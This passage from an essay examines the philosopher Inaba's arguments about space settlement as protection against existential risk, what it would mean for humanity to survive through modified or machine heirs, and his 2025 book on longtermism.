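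He examined the argument properly in 2022, in *巨大事故，グローバル災害と人類の未来* (Giant Accidents, Global Disasters and the Future of Humanity), a research note based on a trial lecture for high-school students. He begins with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that large, complex and tightly connected systems, such as nuclear power stations, will eventually have serious accidents. He then turns to existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a threat that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom points out that people cannot learn to deal with such threats by trial and error, because the first failure may leave no chance to try again.

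Inaba adds that ordinary insurance would fail as well. After an earthquake, insurers elsewhere can pay, and the victims can spend the money on goods from undamaged regions. A disaster that killed billions might leave too few insurers to meet the claims and no working currency to pay in. The survivors could rely only on food, fuel and other supplies that earlier generations had stored.

With settlements on other worlds, a disaster that ruined Earth would be a local one. As an invented example, if three communities each had an independent 1 in 10 chance of destruction over some period, the chance of losing all three would be 1 in 1,000. To keep a disaster from spreading, Inaba wants the communities to be self-sufficient and physically separate, exchanging at most knowledge and information. This would stop an epidemic, but not a hostile computer program, which can travel by radio.

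Inaba thinks even a colony of about a million people could keep a copy of human knowledge and of the genetic information of Earth's living things. He considers this important because a global disaster, unlike a local one, could destroy basic science and technology. He does not imagine the colonies as lifeboats, since building homes for billions of people and moving them there could take centuries. In the contact paper, he adds that dispersal could make trial and error possible again. If humanity's descendants split into very different groups that still shared what they knew, some could learn from a catastrophe that struck others.

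### Who would pay, and who would decide?

Bostrom thinks existential risks call for a singleton, his term for a single body that can make and enforce decisions for the whole world. Inaba defends Bostrom against the suspicion of recommending dictatorship, since a singleton could in principle be a liberal democracy. But a singleton that built colonies would probably lose control of them, because each would supply its own energy and materials, and messages would take too long for all of them to decide anything together. Inaba thinks a single decision-making body could cover at most one community on one planet, moon or asteroid.

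No singleton exists yet, and Inaba cannot find anyone else with a strong motive to pay for colonies. A catastrophe may be likely in the very long run, but most people now alive will probably never see one, so they would be paying to preserve an abstract human heritage rather than to save themselves or their families. Many might agree that colonies would be good for humanity, but humanity cannot make a decision or sign a contract. The largest bodies that can are states and alliances, and none of them has enough to gain. For most environmental threats, looking after Earth would also be cheaper and more reliable than leaving it.

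He therefore expects colonies, if they come at all, to result from scattered ventures by groups and businesses pursuing their own interests, as often happened in the past. Inaba gives some support for this in the contact paper, where he observes that since the industrial revolution inventors have often made things nobody wanted and created the demand afterwards. He therefore cannot rule out settlement as a large business.

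In a long endnote to the 2022 paper, Inaba goes beyond prediction and defends letting some people go ahead on their own. He argues as an impartial observer, not as one of those who want to save themselves. This observer would be glad if anybody survived to guard the seeds of civilisation, and thinks tolerating a few egoists is more likely to achieve this than building a legitimate world authority. Inaba calls the position a kind of utilitarianism and compares it to that of an ecologist or keeper looking after a species. Someone in this position acts for humanity's good as they see it, without insisting on first persuading people as equals.

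This is very different from the 2016 book, where Inaba asked what a liberal society could justify as a public project. His keeper resembles Daneel, who also protects humanity without asking it, but the keeper has very little power and may do no more than leave the egoists alone. A liberal has no reason to object if the egoists harm nobody and pay their own way. The objection arises when they take resources that belong to everyone or settle workers who cannot leave.

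The plan also has a practical weakness, because egoists would have to build colonies able to outlive Earth, and profit gives them little reason to do so. A mining company could store a copy of human knowledge cheaply. But keeping enough people and factories in the colony to make every spare part would cost far more than buying the parts from Earth, and a colony that relied on those shipments would not last long after they stopped.

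## What it would mean for humanity to survive

A colony might preserve human knowledge after a disaster on Earth, but by then its people could be modified humans, robots or uploads. Anyone who built it to save humanity would need to know whether such people counted as humanity. In his 2021 note on intergenerational ethics, Inaba asks what would have to happen for everybody to agree that humanity had survived or died out. He finds the question harder than it looks, and starts with the one writer he thinks answers it fairly clearly.

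### Bostrom and the wish not to die

As Inaba reads him, Nick Bostrom defines existential risk strictly as the risk that humanity never reaches a posthuman civilisation. A world where people lived comfortably for millions of years without changing would therefore count as a catastrophe. Inaba complains that Bostrom defines such a civilisation inconsistently, in one place as a society that has developed every technology the laws of physics allow, and in another as a society of beings with far greater mental and physical powers than ours. Inaba takes the underlying idea to be a society in which individuals no longer have to die, though nobody could escape death without at some point ceasing to be a natural human.

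On this reading, transhumanists take no comfort in humanity surviving and civilisation advancing if they will not be there themselves. Inaba calls this attitude coherent, though far from common sense. He thinks the common-sense view is vaguer, because people who hope that humanity will survive have not said exactly what they are hoping for.

Bostrom's papers support only part of this. *Existential Risks* (2002) does count endless stagnation as an existential risk, as Inaba says. But it also lists disasters that happen after a posthuman civilisation has arisen, such as a slow loss of everything we value, so reaching that stage isn't enough for Bostrom. He wants to end ageing, but personal survival isn't his main argument. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he bases the utilitarian case for reducing existential risk on the enormous number of people who could live in the future.

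Other writers also have broader aims than the ones Inaba describes. In the Japanese translation of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord says the main reason to worry about existential risk is that humanity could lose its whole future. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan lists new senses, extraordinary mathematical ability and indefinitely long lives among transhumanist aims. Inaba describes one kind of transhumanist well, but another kind might want these things mainly for their grandchildren.

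### Does the species matter as well as its members?

Inaba compares three views of what people owe to later generations. One is that only individuals matter, so "humanity" is just a name for all of them, and looking after them is enough to look after the species. Some philosophers developed this view by extending John Rawls's social contract across time. Critics replied that nobody can make a contract with people who do not exist, and that earlier generations affect later ones but not the reverse. Inaba thinks approaches like Derek Parfit's are now more influential. In his version, planners balance the rights and welfare of different generations from outside, while ordinary people care for the next generation and encourage it to do the same.

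On a rival view, which Inaba also considers common sense, the species has some importance of its own, because individuals can become human only in a society that raises them. Governments would then need a goal for humanity as a whole and have to pursue it without sacrificing particular people or generations. On the most extreme view, individuals matter only for what they contribute to the species. Inaba calls this totalitarianism and doubts that many people would openly defend it today.

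Inaba does not discuss a case in which everyone freely decides to have no children and lives happily to the end. If only individuals matter, it is hard to name anyone these people wrong, although a total utilitarian could still regret the happy lives that nobody would live. If the species matters too, they destroy something valuable even though they harm no one.

Inaba's example of someone who values the species as well as its members is Hans Jonas, who wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Jonas argued that people who do not exist have no rights, so present people cannot owe them anything. He held that present people instead have a duty to the idea of humanity, which Inaba takes to be something that already exists.

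This avoids what Parfit called the non-identity problem. A large decision, such as a country's choice of energy supply, changes who meets whom and therefore which children are born. If the choice turns out badly, the people born later cannot complain that another choice would have been better for them, because had it been made, they would never have existed. For Jonas, present people can still ask what sort of future people they want there to be.

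Inaba agrees that people always decide in the present, with one past and many possible futures. He thinks it is impossible or meaningless to be fair to generations in different possible futures, only one of which will happen. He expects to conclude that people should compare these futures using the best information they have and choose the one in which humanity as a whole will flourish most. Fairness between generations within that future would be desirable but secondary. He says he has not yet proved this.

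The danger is that people alive today will impose their narrow ideas on everyone who comes after them. Inaba suspects that Jonas worried about this too, with Marxism in mind. Counting only individuals does not remove the danger, because someone still has to decide which beings to count.

### An essence that nobody fully knows

Inaba warns against trying to settle what humanity's survival would mean by listing whatever makes people human and making sure their descendants keep it. He argues that people do not fully know what they value, and know even less about what is essential to being human.

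He explains why using the American philosopher Saul Kripke's idea of an essential property, which is a property that a thing has in every possible world where it exists. We can test whether a property is essential by imagining the thing without it. Aristotle could have died in childhood and never taught philosophy, so teaching philosophy was not essential to him. This method rules out inessential properties one at a time, and the essence is whatever would remain at the end. Inaba concludes that much of any essence is unknown, though it may be knowable.

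Mistakes about most natural things do little harm, because people can correct them later. A mistake about humanity is more dangerous, because people may act on it and change what they misunderstood. Inaba thinks the history of eugenics makes this obvious. Eugenicists were confident they knew which human traits were worth keeping, and governments sterilised people on that basis. With better technology, a similar mistake could remove a trait from everyone, including anyone who might have noticed the loss.

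The argument is a good reason for caution, but it favours natural humans less than it may seem to. Someone who forbids all modification to protect human nature also assumes that they know what human nature is, and that the present body is part of it. The difference is that a society can usually lift a ban later but may be unable to restore a trait that nobody has any more.

### From a heap of sand to a chain of generations

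Inaba then looks for a way to judge whether humanity is surviving without first defining it exactly. He compares humanity to a heap of sand and individuals to the grains. Adding, removing or replacing a few grains leaves the same heap. After enough of these changes, the heap disappears or becomes something else, such as a sandcastle, but nobody can say which grain made the difference.

Biologists also manage without an exact boundary. They study populations, which are groups whose members interbreed and stay fairly similar, and they do not need a fixed number below which a population is extinct. If a population is shrinking and cannot recover, biologists can say with some confidence that it will die out. Inaba suggests judging humanity the same way, but with a measure that reflects how well people live. The simplest candidate, which he admits has problems, is total happiness. If a reliable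 measure of this kind is not falling, humanity is surviving and perhaps flourishing.

This would work for a plague or a long decline in births, but it would help much less if happy machines gradually replaced human beings. The total might then rise throughout, but only if the machines counted as people, which is the point in dispute.

Inaba's other proposal, built by analogy with Parfit's R-relation, deals with this better. An old woman may have almost no direct links of memory and character to her three-year-old self, but an unbroken series of such links still connects the two. The philosopher David Lewis called the relation between all the stages in such a series the I-relation. Parfit thought the R-relation mattered morally, but not the longer series.

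To apply this to humanity, Inaba needs a link between generations. He rejects biological parenthood as that link and instead chooses communication that passes on knowledge and care that mostly goes from older generations to younger ones, because he considers these morally more important. Together they form the Q-relation. The J-relation is the whole chain of Q-relations. If generation 1 raises and teaches generation 2, and generation 2 does the same for generation 3, then generations 1 and 3 have the J-relation even if they never meet.

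Inaba limits the analogy between individuals and humanity because humanity has no counterpart to an individual's first-person stream of consciousness. Even if all minds merged one day, the merged mind would begin at the merger, and people who lived before then would have no part in it. So nothing beyond the chain itself makes humanity one thing over time. Until now, biological reproduction has always come first and supplied the children to teach, but Inaba sees no reason why this must continue.

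Inaba concludes that humanity is a kind of artefact or project, which each generation continues by raising the next. Physics and logic limit what the project can become. It also needs some deliberate planning. A person can live happily for eighty years without a plan, but humanity now affects its own environment and knows about threats such as asteroid impacts, so it should no longer leave its survival to chance. Inaba considers survival the minimum condition for later generations to live freely, not the highest good, and wants only a loose plan for it.

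Kripke's work offers some support that Inaba does not use. Kripke argued that a thing's origin is essential to it, so that nobody could have had different parents. If something similar is true of humanity, descent from earlier people may be one essential feature that its heirs are sure to keep, however much else changes.

### Natural humans, modified humans and machines

Suppose natural humans settle an asteroid and have children whose bodies they have altered for low gravity. The children cannot interbreed with anyone on Earth, but their parents love them and teach them everything they know. Centuries later, their descendants build person-like robots and raise them at home. The robots learn the old languages and the history of Earth, and eventually build and raise robots of their own. By then the last biological settlers have died, so no one on the asteroid has DNA.

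By Inaba's definition, humanity has survived on the asteroid, because each generation has the Q-relation to the next and the whole series forms a J-relation. A biologist would say that the settlers' line had ended. Inaba says that the heirs to present knowledge and values might be biological beings too different to breed with us, or artificially intelligent machines. He also allows that the project may turn out to be only the survival of biological human beings.

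The story can satisfy the definition even if some of its steps are wrong. The settlers altered their children without consent, and the robots' makers may have kept them in bondage for years. But parents who wrong a child can still love and teach it, so the chain continues.

Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, would reject this outcome because he treats it as a basic moral principle that the future has moral worth for us only if we can recognise it as human. Inaba starts from the similar thought that if we traced our ancestors back far enough, we would reach beings we could no longer regard as our own kind, and that the same may be true of our descendants. But the J-relation connects us to both, so the robots on the asteroid may be heirs of humanity even if we would not recognise them.

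Inaba faces a difficulty that Hoel does not. He says that the J-relation, like Lewis's I-relation, seems to have little moral importance compared with the shorter links that make it up. If so, it is unclear why anyone alive now should care whether the chain lasts another thousand generations. The best answer may be that caring for children includes wanting them to be able to raise children of their own. Each generation then has a reason to continue the chain, even if it does not care directly about distant generations.

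### Heirs who feel nothing, or who kill their parents

Inaba takes seriously Bostrom's fear that evolution and technology may not preserve what we value. Consciousness, for example, was probably useful to our ancestors but may not always be useful. The robots on the asteroid could protect and teach their successors without experiencing anything. The definition of the Q-relation would not exclude them unless caring for somebody requires feelings, and Inaba does not say whether it does. His test for a person-like robot, that people cannot help treating it as a person, would not distinguish them from conscious robots either.

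Inaba could make consciousness a condition of survival, but that would fix part of the essence of humanity in advance. It would be more consistent to apply his own warning and say that people who do not know whether consciousness is essential should avoid any irreversible step that might end it. This would not rule out robot heirs permanently, but it would be a strong reason to keep conscious beings among humanity's successors until people knew much more.

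Chains can also branch. If one group of settlers modifies its children and another refuses, both lines have the J-relation to the same ancestors, so both are humanity. This fits Inaba's hope that scattered settlements would protect against extinction. But the definition doesn't help a society choose between the two lines if it can support only one, because humanity would survive either way. To make that choice, Inaba relies on comparing how much humanity would flourish in each future, but he has not said how to measure flourishing.

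It may be impossible to find a neutral measure. Inaba discusses the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences, which change a person's values, so that they would judge the choice to have one differently before and after. He uses this work to criticise Parfit's account of individual lives, but the problem applies at least as well to a species. Modified descendants might pity those who stayed natural, who might in turn be horrified by them, and both groups would be glad of their ancestors' choices.

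Inaba has not always made care a condition of survival. In his 2022 note on global disasters, he suggests that survival is easiest to understand as the inheritance of knowledge. Humanity survives if a community somewhere lives by the culture and knowledge that humanity has accumulated. By this standard, machines that nobody had raised would count as the survival of humanity if they found an archive after the last human died and learned its contents. They would not count under the 2021 definition, because nobody had cared for them. The two definitions also give different results if the survivors of a disaster raise their children lovingly but forget nearly all science. Those families would continue the Q-relation with whatever they could still teach, but it is doubtful whether they would inherit enough to meet the 2022 standard.

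The 2021 definition seems better, since a library can outlast everyone who might have wanted to read it. But care in the Q-relation goes mainly from parents to children, so children who were raised well and then murdered their parents would still continue the chain. Inaba would condemn the murders as a violation of rights, but he could not describe them as the end of humanity. This is odd, given that he criticises Parfit's account of intergenerational ethics for neglecting past generations. He could fix this by also requiring heirs to care for the people who raised them, at least while those people are alive.

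Inaba ends the 2021 note by asking whether the project is more like keeping a state or company going or like protecting an endangered species. Unlike animals in a conservation plan, citizens and employees can help decide what their institution becomes. A year later he compared his own position to that of an ecologist or keeper, which is closer to conservation. The comparison with a state seems more suitable if future generations are to have any say in what humanity is.

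### Longtermism and the 2025 book

In September 2025, Kodansha published Inaba's *Ethics for a Humanity That May Perish*, subtitled "Longtermism, Transhumans, Space Expansion". The title refers to extinction, which Inaba had excluded from his 2016 book on space ethics. He opens with *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind*, Hayao Miyazaki's story of a poisoned far-future Earth and the subject of a book Inaba published in 1996. In Miyazaki's manga, an ancient civilisation has altered human beings to tolerate the poison and stored the eggs of a gentler race to replace them once the world is clean. The heroine destroys the eggs because she refuses to let people long dead decide what humanity should be, which is very close to Inaba's worry about fixing an essence for one's descendants.

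In a chapter called "The Greatest Happiness of the Greatest Number", Inaba then explains longtermism and traces it to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer's renewal of utilitarianism. This starting point differs from the wish for personal immortality that Inaba had found in Bostrom. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to everyone's happiness has a reason to care about people in the distant future, even without living to meet them.

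Kodansha advertises the book as a close look at an idea that has become hugely popular in Silicon Valley, and at the latest posthumanist thought. Kessler (2024) gives some support to the claim about Silicon Valley in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, which calls longtermism an important source of ideas for leading figures in the technology industry. Kessler, a critic of longtermism, argues that it changes how people understand their place in history.

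Longtermism has also gained support among effective altruists, who try to do the most good possible with each unit of money or effort. In *長期主義と動物擁護* (Longtermism and Animal Advocacy), Watahiki (2025) examines how this view leads some longtermists to give low priority to the welfare of farm animals. Watahiki replies with the researcher Yip Fai Tse's point that if there is even a small chance that factory farming will continue into the far future, the expected number of animals in it is enormous. A utilitarian like Singer would have to weigh their suffering against the happiness of humanity's heirs. Inaba's Q-relation does not take the animals into account, and a generation could pass on factory farming with the rest of its knowledge.
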